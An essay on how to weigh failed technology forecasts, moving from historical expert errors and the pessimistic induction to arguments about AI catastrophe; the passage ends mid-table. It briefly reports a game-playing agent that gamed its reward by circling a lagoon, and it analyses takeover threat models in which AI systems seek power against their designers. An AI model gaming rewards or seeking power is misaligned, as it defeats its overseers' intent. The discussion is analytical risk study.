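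The formula also assumes that an argument which fails to track the truth carries no information. Such an argument can mislead if its errors lean one way, and then the listener should correct for bias too. Telling bias from noise requires checking both high and low forecasts against outcomes. If forecasts of disaster are merely noisy, disasters given a 90% chance will happen less than 90% of the time, and those given a 10% chance will happen more than 10% of the time. If the forecasters are biased towards alarm, disasters will happen less often than forecast in both groups.

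A record made up entirely of confident claims can show that people were overconfident, but not whether someone who hears a low estimate should raise it. Raemon's nine predictions were all at 60 or 70%, and a list of alarms leaves out forecasts that weren't alarming.

Some writers claim to know the direction of the errors. *Technology Forecasting*, an essay on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that people who call a technology impossible tend to picture a single series of necessary steps and give up when one looks too hard, although there are usually many routes and only one has to work. If this is right, readers should give such technologies a higher probability than these forecasters do. Kahneman and Tversky described the opposite error in planners, who are too optimistic because they overlook how many things must all go right. Both accounts may be correct about their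 own cases. But measuring the bias in claims of impossibility would require a fair sample of them, including the many that have held up, and the usual evidence is a handful of famous mistakes.

### Why chosen examples weigh so little

Muehlhauser noticed that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting is feasible rest on anecdotes, either a few forecasts that look prescient in hindsight or a few that failed badly. Both kinds are easy to find, so a short list of either shouldn't change a probability much.

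The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, and Yudkowsky, in an essay on AI, warned against relying on eminent scientists who say that a technology is impossible or far off. They supported this with nearly the same few cases, all about flight or nuclear energy. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, agreed with their conclusion but thought they gave the cases too much weight. He guessed that they had looked for failures or already knew of some that suited the point. If so, the cases show only that people who wanted examples of experts' mistakes could find four. Aird thought that finding four would be almost as likely if experts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time.

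A calculation supports him. Suppose history records 1,000 confident forecasts by experts. If 99% were right, there should be about ten failures, and the chance of at least four is 99%. If only 1% were right, there are certain to be at least four. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.01, so four examples of failure should barely change the listener's view of how often experts are wrong. If four forecasts were instead drawn at random, the chance that all four were failures would be 96% if 1% of forecasts were right, and one in a hundred million if 99% were right. Four failures found this way would therefore favour the hypothesis that experts are nearly always wrong by 96 million to one.

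One reader of Aird's essay objected that small samples can be very informative. For example, someone with no idea what a gram is learns a lot from the weight of one sweet from a packet. Aird agreed but replied that how people choose the sample matters more than its size. The sweet's weight is informative because nobody searched the packet for the heaviest one.

Hand-picked examples are informative when there are few cases to choose from. If history recorded only ten confident forecasts instead of 1,000, and experts were right 99% of the time, the chance of finding at least four failures would be about 1 in 500,000. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made a related point in reply to Aird. If there have been only a hundred important technological advances, and aeroplanes and nuclear weapons both took nearly everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of important advances have done so. He thought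 the two might belong among the top twenty, in which case at least 10% of that group did. This is a good way to get evidence from an anecdote, but it requires a list of important advances compiled without regard to which were surprising. Kokotajlo suggested that a collection of sudden technological jumps he and colleagues had assembled would be a fairer sample. Those jumps were probably more surprising than average too, but nobody had chosen them to show that experts were wrong.

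### Rutherford, Fermi and Wright

Aird also doubted that the cases were clear failures to begin with. He drew most of his doubts from Ord's own footnotes.

One of Ord's cases, which Alexander also liked, is Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy and Szilard's idea the next morning. Ord adds in a footnote that historians dispute the exact timing, and that Rutherford's confidence annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong. He also mentions a suggestion that Rutherford knew better and wanted to hide a possible weapon. Aird thought a forecast's failure was less surprising if the forecast had prompted someone to disprove it than if it had happened to come a day too early.

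A reader answered that this makes matters worse, because a forecaster can hardly foresee that a dismissal will inspire the discovery. Aird largely conceded the point. The reader is right if we are deciding whether to rely on an expert's denial, since the reason the denial failed then makes no difference. But it matters that Rutherford may have been hiding his real opinion if we are asking how well experts judge what is feasible, because if he was, his statement is no evidence about his judgement.

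In 1939, Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". When someone asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Less than four years later, Fermi was in charge of the first reactor.

Fermi gave a probability of 10% to what happened, so the outcome favours a forecaster who had said 50% over him by 5 to 1. If he had meant 1%, the ratio would be 50 to 1. One event can't show whether Fermi was well calibrated, so Aird wanted to see a wider, fairly chosen range of his predictions.

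Several readers thought the number made less difference than Aird supposed. One pointed out that if experts say "remote" when they mean 10%, the public cannot learn from their words whether a technology is close, which was Ord and Yudkowsky's worry. In reply, Aird suggested asking experts for probabilities, as someone asked Fermi, though he admitted that many would refuse. He seems right that vague language and bad estimates need different remedies, because asking for a number makes an expert's view clearer but not more accurate.

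The evidence about Wilbur Wright is the weakest. In a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, he said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. Wright is the only source for the remark, and he reported it seven years later, when the story made his speech more impressive. Aird suggested that Wright might have invented or misremembered the remark, or made it in frustration. Frustration is quite plausible, because the brothers' 1901 glider had performed badly but they still built another. Even if Wright meant the remark, he made it once, in private, so it shows little about forecasts that experts publish.

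Ord also refers to a long list of eminent scientists who thought heavier-than-air flight impossible or decades away. Aird checked two quotations from such a list. One seemed genuine, but he found the other only on pages that gave no source. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, made a narrower claim about dates. He wrote that people had foreseen both flight and nuclear weapons, but some thought them fifty years away when they were two years away, and others had expected them decades too soon. Random error would produce mistakes in both directions, so even if he is right, these examples give no reason to think that a new forecast of a distant date is too late rather than too early.

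One reader complained that Aird had too many ways to excuse a failed prediction. It could be private, badly worded, insincere or self-defeating, and an average expert prediction from the twentieth century would probably have at least one of these flaws. The objection is serious because someone who already knows the results can make any group of experts look reliable by excusing failures, or foolish by hunting for them. The fair procedure is to decide which predictions count before looking at how they turned out, as Lawless in effect did with his list of technology scares.

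Aird concluded that the cases should not change people's minds much unless they started out thinking that experts are almost certainly right. The cases are decisive against that view, because one clear failure refutes a claim that there are none. Ord needed little more than this, because he argued only that people should not bet their lives on an expert's denial.

### Abandoned scientific theories

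Philosophers of science have debated a similar inference for decades. Scientific realists believe that our best theories are at least roughly true, and their main argument is that the theories' success would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, responded with a list of once-successful theories whose central objects do not exist, according to current science. These objects include phlogiston, a substance thought to escape from burning things; caloric, a fluid thought to carry heat; and the ether, a medium through which light was thought to travel. For every successful old theory whose objects still seem real, he wrote, one could find half a dozen whose objects do not. Many philosophers have taken him to conclude that our own successful theories are probably false too, an argument known as the pessimistic induction.

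Laudan's six-to-one ratio was a guess. He admitted that a proper test would need an extensive search of the historical record, which he could not do in his paper. His examples, like Ord's, disprove the claim that successful theories are always true, but they cannot show how often such theories are false.

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argued that the conclusion would not follow even if the history were right. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, use a medical test to explain the problem. One person in a thousand has a disease. The test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Of a thousand people, about 51 will test positive and only one of them will be ill, so a positive result means about a 2% chance of illness. The chance is this low, even though the test is quite accurate, because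 the disease is so rare.

In Lewis's argument, a theory's success is the positive test result and its truth is the disease. To use invented figures, suppose scientists in some past period proposed 1,000 theories, of which 10 were true. All 10 succeeded, and so did 60 of the 990 false ones. False theories then outnumber true ones by six to one among the successes, as Laudan guessed, and only 14% of the successful theories are true. Now suppose that half of the 1,000 theories proposed today are true, and that success is just as good a test as before. All 500 true ones succeed and so do about 30 of the false ones, so 94% of the successful theories are true. The whole difference comes from the base rate.

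Magnus and Callender made the same objection to the realists' argument from success, which also needs to assume that true theories are fairly common. Since nobody can find out what share of all theories are true, they thought neither side could win, and they recommended arguing about particular cases instead. For example, physicists came to believe in atoms because of specific experiments, not because they reasoned that theories about atoms usually turn out to be true.

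Philosophers still disagree about the charge. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, objected that nobody can say which theories belong in the class of false and unsuccessful ones. It might include only the proposals of eminent scientists, or everything ever published in a journal. He also thought Laudan was trying to show only that success is no reason to call a theory true, not that any present theory is false. On the realists' side, *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) replies that realists defend only well-established theories, a much narrower class. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replies that the charge wrongly assumes theories are drawn at random. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, still saw little hope for a purely probabilistic version of the realists'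 argument.

Arguments about technology also need a base rate. Even if many convincing warnings proved false, convincing warnings can still be a good sign of danger if most of the things people warned about in those days were harmless. Saatsi's reading of Laudan also applies here. Failures can remove a reason to believe a claim without giving a reason to believe the opposite. Someone who sets r to zero is left with b, whatever its value, and has not shown that the technology is safe.

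Counts of failed forecasts can mislead when most of the failures come from one source, as with the RAND report in Mullins's study. Saatsi retells an example from the philosopher Marc Lange that shows why. A company's board has ten seats, and its membership has changed 240 times in ten years. A new member might expect most of the board to be gone within a year, but all 240 changes may have been in one seat, while the other nine directors stayed throughout.

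Roush, in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, adds that our predecessors' unreliability counts against us only if someone shows that it is relevant to our own reliability. As with Ehrlich's error, the link has to be a shared method or assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* makes the similar point that a sweeping induction from old theories ignores the fresh evidence for present ones. It also describes the optimistic lesson that the physiologist Charles Richet drew from the history of science in 1895, when others were calling science bankrupt. His example, as hand-picked as Laudan's, was that two researchers in 1823 had been almost certain that nobody would ever isolate the substance that colours blood, but chemists had done it forty years later.

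Forecasts have one large advantage over theories, because everyone can see what happened once the date arrives. As Magnus and Callender point out, a true theory never shows any further symptom of being true. Laudan had to judge old theories by current ones, and *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* repeats the objection that this is self-undermining if he then concludes that the current ones are false. Checking a forecast that people would hibernate for months does not require trusting a current theory of that kind. Researchers can also count both the failures and the successes in a complete list of old forecasts, as Albright did, so for many technologies they could find the base rate that philosophers lack. They cannot do this for a catastrophe that would leave nobody to count it, so they must take the base rate from less severe events and argue about which of those are similar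 enough.

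## Do the failures count against optimistic plans, catastrophe arguments or both?

People who disagree about the base rate for a catastrophe could still make progress if past failures showed whom to trust less, those with plans or those with warnings. The objector who replied to *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* thought the failures could not show this. In full, the symmetry objection runs as follows:

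1. The players failed because people reason badly about unfamiliar things that they cannot test.
2. Anyone who makes a plan for a technology that does not yet exist is reasoning about such things.
3. So is anyone who argues that the technology will end in catastrophe.
4. The players' failures are therefore an equally good reason to distrust both.

Some readers replied that the players' weakness was more specific than bad reasoning. Others agreed that the weakness was general but argued that it harms plans more than catastrophe arguments, because a plan has many parts or faces an opponent. Still others accepted the conclusion and distrusted both.

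### Believing what the plan needs

One reader replied that the players had repeatedly adopted optimistic assumptions because those assumptions supported a plan. If people generally do this, they should demand much stronger evidence that a plan will work, not just be more uncertain about everything. Raemon agreed that his essay was mostly about making plans. He also admitted to some confirmation bias, because his first thought had been that the players were doing just what Yudkowsky complained about. He put the chance of an AI disaster somewhere between 10% and 90%.

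But the players knew that the level had a solution, which made their inference partly reasonable. Suppose a player gives assumption X a 10% chance, then looks for a solution that works without X and finds none. Either X is true and no such solution exists, or X is false and she missed one. If she would miss such a solution half the time, Bayes' rule raises the probability of X from 10% to 18%. To reach 70%, she would have to believe that she would miss it only about 5% of the time. The players were right to become more confident in their assumptions, but they became much too confident because they overestimated their ability to find alternatives.

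The same mistake makes people too pessimistic when a solution isn't guaranteed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a problem has no solution, a 45% chance that it has one that works without X, and a 5% chance that its only solution needs X. Someone looks for a solution without X and fails. If she would miss an existing one half the time, she should now think it 65% likely that the problem has no solution. If she wrongly believes she would miss it only 5% of the time, she will think it 87% likely. The probability that the only solution needs X barely changes in either case.

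This calculation supports the objector. Overestimating how thorough a search has been leads to false hope when a solution certainly exists, and to false despair when it may not. The exercise is therefore a reason to distrust both hopeful planners and pessimists who see no way out. However, the game's designers had hidden a solution, whereas a real problem may not have one. A long search that finds nothing may therefore be somewhat better evidence that a real problem has no solution.

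One objection is that people do not reason like this and simply choose the hopeful option. Another participant had the impression that people who think about AI risk assume for emotional reasons that a solution exists. That may be true, but nobody measured it, and people who give warnings have motives too. Someone who has spent ten years warning of a danger may have a reputation and friendships that depend on it. People who think AI is harmless rarely go into AI safety, so its experts are probably more pessimistic than other informed people. Staff at AI companies have an incentive to play down the danger.

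A list of feared dangers can also mislead when nobody has a motive to mislead. The researcher Ben Garfinkel wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who study threats to human survival worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. He thought it reasonable, on first hearing of some risks, to give them about a 10% chance of ending in such a disaster by default. Suppose there are ten such risks and one is real. If researchers understood all ten, they would dismiss nine. If they can understand only five, the other five stay at 10% and end up near the top of the list. The 10% estimate may still be right for those five, but they rank high because nobody understands them.

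Researchers could test whether motive explains the direction of the errors by paying some players to solve levels and others to prove them unsolvable, using a mix of solvable and unsolvable levels. If the second group wrongly declared levels unsolvable as often as the first believed in false solutions, the errors would follow what people want to be true. One reader suggested including unsolvable levels, but nobody in the discussion reported trying it.

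### Ten parts of a cipher

Cryptographers advise people not to invent their own ciphers, because many people have confidently done so and others have then found major flaws. One reader pointed out that people take this record as evidence that a new cipher will probably fail, not that predictions of success and failure are equally doubtful. The reader thought a plan for safe AI was similar, because any one of its many potential weaknesses could ruin it. If ten parts must all be right and each has a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance of complete success is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%.

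A claim is conjunctive if all of its parts must hold for it to be true, and disjunctive if only one must. The claim that the cipher is secure is conjunctive. If the ten parts were instead safeguards, any one of which was enough to prevent a disaster, the claim that they will prevent it would be disjunctive. The probability of all ten failing would be 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0006%.

Both calculations assume that the parts fail independently. Suppose instead that each part has a 5% chance of failing if the designer understands the field and a 55% chance if not. If both cases are equally likely, each part still has a 30% chance of failing on average, but the results change greatly.

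| How the ten parts fail | All ten work | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.8% | 0.0006% |
| Partly together (5% or 55% each) | 30% | 0.13% |
| Always together | 70% | 30% |

A shared cause of failure makes a plan that needs every part more likely to succeed, but makes a set of backups less likely to succeed. This weakens the cipher argument, because the reader had described general uncertainty about whether a part's chance of failure is below 30%. In the middle row, where that chance could be either 5% or 55%, complete success is about ten times as likely as the reader calculated. The uncertainty lowers the chance of success below 2.8% only if the average chance of failure is above 30%.

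localdeity, in *All of localdeity's Comments + Replies*, called it a simple mathematical fact that more safeguards make joint failure less likely unless the failures are perfectly correlated. This is true, but the improvement may be small. With independent failures, a tenth safeguard cuts the chance of total failure by 70%, but in the middle row it cuts it by only 45%. localdeity also thought it was easier to ask what a new safeguard does that the others don't than to estimate its chance of failing. That is a good way to look for shared causes. Another participant doubted that it would be enough for AI. Engineers can store data reliably on unreliable equipment because a well-understood theory tells them how errors behave and how to correct them. Nobody has such a theory for AI, so it's hard to know which row of the table applies.

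John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that a plan is certain to fail if any surprise can defeat it, because there are always surprises in a new field. He thought newcomers misunderstood this when they dismissed a possible failure as unlikely, since it was only one example of the many surprises their plan could not survive. Another researcher, Quintin Pope, replied that reasoning correctly without experiments is very hard, so the reasons people give for dismissing a plan are often wrong too. Both points seem right. Wentworth's is a good reason to add backups to a plan, and Pope's is a reason to doubt any particular proof that a plan must fail.

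People who are advised not to design their own cipher can instead use one that many others have already tried to break. In the late 1990s the American standards institute published fifteen candidates for a new encryption standard and invited everyone to attack them. Cryptographers found flaws in one, Magenta, as soon as its designers presented it. The winner became the standard in 2001, and nobody has published a practical way to break it. When *Please, Don’t Roll Your Own Metaethics* applied the same advice to philosophical theories about the nature of morality, a reader asked what else people were supposed to do. Planners for a new technology have the same difficulty, because no plan has survived years of attack. The advice therefore counts against every plan and can't help anyone choose between them.

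### Opponents and accidents

Another reader argued that it is harder to build something that must withstand an opponent than something that must withstand nature, as a prison is harder to get right than a bridge. The designers of Baba Is You wanted to mislead the player, so the exercise may be a fair model of a security problem. This reader expected people's first plans to succeed much more often in a game about building bridges.

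The difference can be large. Suppose again that ten parts each have a 30% chance of containing a flaw. If weather and ordinary use expose only one flaw in ten, each part has a 3% chance of failing, and the structure has a 74% chance of surviving (0.97¹⁰). An opponent who finds every flaw reduces that chance to 2.8% (0.7¹⁰).

This argument applies to a technology only if someone or something is looking for flaws, can find ones the designers missed, and can exploit them before anyone repairs them. Thieves and hostile governments meet these conditions for ciphers, but a dam has no such opponent unless someone attacks it. In AI the opponent would be the system itself. It would need to have aims that conflict with its designers', or at least search so hard for a high score that it finds unintended ways to get one. Systems have already done the latter on a small scale. In 2016, OpenAI researchers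 trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race.

The boat example shows that a system can find a flaw in its instructions without being hostile, but not that a more capable system would defeat every attempt to correct it. Someone who already believes the second claim has good reason to expect most safety plans to fail, but that claim is a large part of the catastrophe argument. If the objector doubts that argument because people reason badly about unfamiliar things, it is circular to reply that plans deserve more distrust because the AI will be a formidable opponent.

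### Distrusting both

Several readers thought people should distrust both the plans and the warnings. One favoured radical uncertainty, which means assigning less probability to every outcome anyone can describe and leaving a large share for outcomes no one can describe.

But the remainder has to include some chance of catastrophe, and it's easy to assume a value for that chance without noticing. One critic complained that a sceptical essay on AI risk treated "nobody can know the probability" as evidence that the probability was very low. The essay had recommended policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the critic asked why it hadn't also recommended policies that would help if the risk were high. The opposite mistake is to assume a high chance of catastrophe because no plan looks convincing.

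A failed plan leads to catastrophe only if the technology is on course for disaster when nobody acts, nothing else prevents the disaster, and people cannot recover once they notice the failure. In the earlier example, disaster had an 80% chance without the plan, and the plan had an 80% chance of success. Assuming instead that the plan will fail raises the overall chance of disaster from 16% to 80%. If disaster had only a 2% chance without the plan, the same change would raise the overall chance from 0.4% to 2%.

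Many people expect no disaster for reasons that do not depend on a plan. For example, they may think that customers will refuse to buy a system that keeps disobeying them. One critic of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, complained that people there often mistake an argument that things will probably be fine for a claim that a plan guarantees it. The critic was right that attacking a plan does not answer such an argument, although the argument may still be wrong.

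When several groups have plans, it also matters whether one success protects everyone. Two people who disagree about this could distrust each plan equally and still expect opposite outcomes. Suppose ten companies develop a dangerous technology, and each company's safety plan has an independent 20% chance of working. If one working plan is enough to protect everyone, the chance of disaster is the chance that all ten fail, which is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If one failure is enough to cause disaster, the chance of avoiding it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

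### Is catastrophe a long chain too?

If plans are doubtful because they have many uncertain parts, the same test should apply to arguments for catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, wrote one of the most explicit of these arguments in 2021. He divided the path to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

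| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level, and can afford to | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some systems will seek power against their designers' intentions and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
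| This will grow until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product of these six probabilities is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The six average 64%, a little below the 70% that the reader gave each part of a cipher. So someone who rejects a plan because it depends on ten uncertain steps should also notice that Carlsmith's catastrophe depends on six.

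Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2022 that survival, rather than ruin, depends on many things all going right, so a single failure would lead to ruin. In his view, the world must be in a state where someone can use advanced AI to make things better, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisation that builds the AI must be run well enough to use the solution. If each condition had an independent 50% chance of being met, all three would hold only 12.5% of the time, leaving an 87.5% chance of ruin.

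violet hour, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that each supposedly sufficient cause of ruin depends on several assumptions of its own. For example, one cause is that humanity has less than twenty years to prepare. That makes ruin highly likely only if alignment is too hard to solve in the time available. If alignment were fairly easy and competent people worked on it, violet hour would not be more than 90% confident of doom. This objection can change the result a lot. If each missing condition leads to ruin only half the time, the chance of ruin in the example above falls from 87.5% to 58%.

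### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky has criticized the method that Carlsmith used. He uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an event look improbable by listing many stages it must pass through and multiplying their probabilities. He argued that people who do this often forget that passing one stage makes the next more likely, are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and overlook ways the event could happen without some of the stages.

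His main example was a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance at each, Trump would win about 2% of the time. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the first stages is probably stronger than he looked, so the later probabilities should have been higher. If the six probabilities had been 50, 70, 80, 85, 90 and 95%, Trump's chance would have been about 20%.

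The example illustrates the mistake well but, like other hand-picked cases, doesn't show how common it is. The outcome favours a forecaster who said 20% over one who said 2% by ten to one, but it is evidence about only one forecast.

In principle, Carlsmith avoided the first error by estimating each probability on the assumption that the earlier claims were true, but he may still have set some probabilities too low. Raising the four lowest to 80% would bring the result to 31%, and raising the five lowest to 90% would bring it to 56%. He also left out other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as people deliberately using AI to cause harm.

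But the fallacy is equally tempting for people who expect disaster. Soares's argument makes survival look unlikely by listing the conditions for it, and the cipher calculation makes a plan's success look unlikely in the same way. Both are open to the criticisms Yudkowsky made of Silver. An organisation competent enough to solve alignment is probably also more competent at using the solution, so the three conditions for survival are unlikely to be independent. If they always held or failed together, the chance of survival would be 50% instead of 12.5%.

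One defender of Soares found his case for many routes to disaster convincing and thought that he and Yudkowsky had shown multiple-stage estimates to be unreliable in general. But the defender sensibly added that this doesn't mean nothing is conjunctive, or that people can call AI risk disjunctive without studying the problem. Listing the stages is still useful because people can see where they disagree. Multiplying the stages' probabilities becomes misleading when nobody has checked how the stages are related.

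Readers of *The bullseye framework*, an essay against the view that AI will end in doom, debated whether one AI system would become better than 99.9% of workers at many different tasks. One expected a general-purpose system to improve at all of them together, as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 at nearly everything. Another replied that people's abilities are correlated too, yet the chance of finding one person in the top 0.1% at every task is still tiny. For ten tasks, that chance would be 0.001¹⁰, or one in a million trillion trillion, if the abilities were independent, and one in a thousand if they always went together. Multiplying the separate probabilities for an AI system would be correct only if its abilities were independent, so a forecaster has to find out how closely they are linked.

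### Are consistent stories always less hopeful?

In a dialogue with the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, published in February 2022 as part of the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Yudkowsky gave a more general reason to distrust plans. He claimed that any consistent story about how something works inside leads to a less optimistic forecast than imagining it with whatever features one would like. He thought people stay hopeful about AI by describing it abstractly. Once they describe a specific system, they find that what gives it one good property takes away another. Shah replied that he did not see why this would be true of every consistent story.

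A reader who sided with Yudkowsky gave cultured meat as an example. According to an analysis the reader cited, larger tanks for growing the meat do better on some measures and smaller tanks do better on others. Forecasters expected progress on every measure because each could improve separately, but improving them all at once would take a tank that was both much larger and much smaller. The reader admitted that Yudkowsky should have said "no more optimistic" instead of "less optimistic", because a wish list is sometimes achievable.

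Shah agreed with this weaker claim but thought it proved little, because someone who freely combined all the best features would put the chance of disaster near zero, and his own estimate was already much higher. He also denied that ignoring the links between features always makes people too hopeful. The reader had illustrated the error with whole numbers. Half of them are even and half are odd, so someone who treats these properties as independent will expect a quarter of all numbers to be both, when none are. Shah replied that half of all numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by 4, so the same person will expect only one in eight to be both, when one in four are.

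The case of OpenAI Five, a program that learned to play the video game Dota 2, resembles Shah's second case. By Shah's account, people listed the abilities it would need, such as long-range planning and coordination with teammates, and thought one algorithm was very unlikely to have them all. Even OpenAI expected to need a special method for planning at several levels. A standard learning algorithm was enough, with some adjustments to its rewards and training conditions.

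Shah was right that multiplying probabilities does not inherently make an estimate too high or too low. If two features each have a 50% chance, the chance of both can be anywhere from 0 to 50%, and multiplying gives the midpoint, 25%. But the reader had found a real problem with searching through several options. Someone who gives each number a 25% chance of being both even and odd will calculate a 68% chance of finding at least one such number in four tries, although none exists. Shah accepted that this kind of search leads to systematic error, but said he did not judge safety plans that way. The players in Raemon's exercise came closer to doing so, because they looked for an assumption that would make their plan work.

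People can make the same error when they look for ways a disaster could happen. A story in which an AI system destroys humanity also combines many features, such as great skill at deceiving people and a goal that conflicts with theirs, and some combinations may be impossible. Yudkowsky's rule therefore also implies that a consistent disaster story should be no more alarming than the worst combination of features anyone can imagine. He can conclude that plans deserve more distrust than warnings only if people are also biased towards hope. The reader said that Yudkowsky believes nearly everyone has this bias, and Shah denied having it.

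Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI risk, suspected a bias in the other direction: people who worry about AI tend to treat any force, however small, as if it were unlimited. If some economic pressure to build dangerous AI exists, they assume that nothing can resist it, and if a regulation would not stop every dangerous project, they call it worthless. She described this as a weak guess, but it suggests that pessimists can also be too abstract. Estimating how strong each force is would be a good test of both hopeful and alarming stories.

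### More attempts instead of better first tries

The objector also suggested looking for ways to get more attempts, which could help whether the plan or the warning is wrong. In the cipher example, each of the ten parts has an independent 70% chance of being right. If the designers can test only the whole cipher and must start afresh after each failure, they will need about 35 attempts on average. If they can test each part separately and replace the ones that fail, they will need only about 14 tests on average.

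Those figures assume that each new attempt is as good as the first and independent of it. Raemon's first three players had three attempts each and failed every time, so more attempts do not help much if people keep misunderstanding the problem in the same way. He also found that experimenting can feel more productive than it is. On his first problem from a book of physics puzzles, he compared several approaches, built models and corrected for things he had missed, but still got the wrong answer. His study partner relied more on thought experiments and got it right.

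In January 2025 Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician working on AI safety, criticized some of the responses to Raemon's essay. Some people had concluded that alignment researchers should practise solving complicated problems in one attempt, but he thought the obvious lesson was to avoid having to. He considered solving such problems in one attempt basically impossible without superhuman help, and thought people who believe they have the perfect plan often do harm. He argued that researchers should instead learn more about AI before settling on a complete plan, and give up on scenarios where they will learn nothing new before the decisive step. He compared this to chess, where beginners make much of the rule against touching a piece before deciding on a move, but strong players in friendly games constantly move the pieces around to show each other what might happen.

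Raemon replied that he had mostly accepted these points by the time he published the essay, but had begun it with a different view, which he thought left it somewhat disjointed. In the 2024 discussion he had already said that he started out mostly believing there would be only one critical attempt, and later gave equal weight to the view that nobody solves remote and complex problems without testing. He still meant his warning for both theorists and experimenters. He agreed with Vaintrob that the plans that work will not be complete at the start, but thought researchers should still be able to explain how their work would help solve the hard parts of the problem. He now plans for surprises, and works backwards from those hard parts while also choosing nearer goals that he can test.

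As other readers pointed out, a failure with a very capable AI may leave no chance to try again. Researchers can test weaker systems first, but a method that works on those may not work on stronger ones. So the advice is most useful where weak and strong systems are similar in the ways that affect whether the method works, and researchers can partly test where that is true.

Vaintrob's advice to give up on worlds with only one attempt comes close to the players' mistake of believing an assumption because they needed it. Someone could say that AI safety is impossible without more attempts, and then believe for that reason that there will be more. But it can make sense to work only on the cases where work might help, as long as this does not make those cases seem more likely. A researcher who thinks there is a 30% chance of getting more attempts can spend all her time preparing for them, but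 should still put the chance at 30%.

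## Can an outcome be predicted when the path to it cannot?

Most failed technology forecasts were about particular devices, dates and uses. Someone can accept that people are bad at such forecasts and still claim to know how something will end, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at almost every mental task, it will kill everybody. They don't claim to know when anyone will build one or what it would do first. They call those questions hard calls and the final outcome an easy call.

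### What makes a call easy

Quirk's review *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two of their examples, a lottery ticket and an ice cube. Nobody can say which numbers a lottery will draw, but any given ticket will almost certainly lose. If the lottery draws six numbers out of 49, only one of about 14 million possible draws wins that ticket the jackpot. The forecast doesn't depend on knowing the draw, because nearly every draw leads to the same result.

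An ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, although nobody can trace its molecules. The melting is predictable because a physical law limits the outcome. A 20-gram cube needs about 6,700 joules to melt, and 200 grams of water at 80°C release that much heat by cooling eight degrees.

A third example is the chess program Stockfish. A beginner can't predict its moves but can be sure of losing to it. This confidence is based on a great many past games and depends on the starting position, since a grandmaster who started a queen ahead would beat Stockfish.

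Yudkowsky and Soares also consider it fairly easy to predict that if physics allows something, somebody will eventually do it. But without a date, this prediction can never be proven wrong. Biologists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, yet nobody is known to have cloned a person.

The book illustrates this kind of foresight with Szilard's 1933 idea of a nuclear chain reaction. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the book's website, adds that Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" and expresses doubt that he had any physical argument for dismissing the idea. But the prediction was not easy for Szilard either. He spent years testing the wrong elements, and in December 1938 he told the British navy that his patent was no longer worth keeping. He withdrew that statement a few weeks later, after hearing that uranium could split.

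Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and listed twelve examples. Six are about superintelligence and remain untested. One is the general rule about physics. The other five have known outcomes, and four of those predictions were right. The exception is Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who fell about ten kilometres from an exploding plane in 1972 and lived. Yudkowsky and Soares mention her as a ray of hope, because even an easy call can fail. Since they chose the examples knowing the results, four out of five does not measure how often easy calls turn out right.

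### Falling costs

Technology costs provide a fairer test. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put themselves in the past, pretended not to know the future, and forecast the costs of 53 technologies by extending each one's average trend. They assumed that the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. If K is the standard deviation of one year's shock and the forecaster has *m* years of data, the variance of the error after τ years is

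K² × (τ + τ²/*m*).

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) attributes the first term to future shocks and the second to misjudging the trend. The error from misjudging the yearly rate grows in proportion to the horizon, so its square grows as τ². With twenty years of data, the two terms are equal at a horizon of twenty years, and beyond that the misjudged trend contributes more to the error.

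Suppose a technology has become 10% cheaper each year for twenty years, and K is 0.15. After five years the variance is 0.0225 × (5 + 25/20), or about 0.14, so the standard deviation is 0.375. After twenty years the standard deviation is 0.95.

| Years ahead | Best forecast, as a share of today's cost | Range that should hold two times in three | Chance that the cost is higher than today |
|---|---|---|---|
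| 1 | 90% | 77–105% | 25% |
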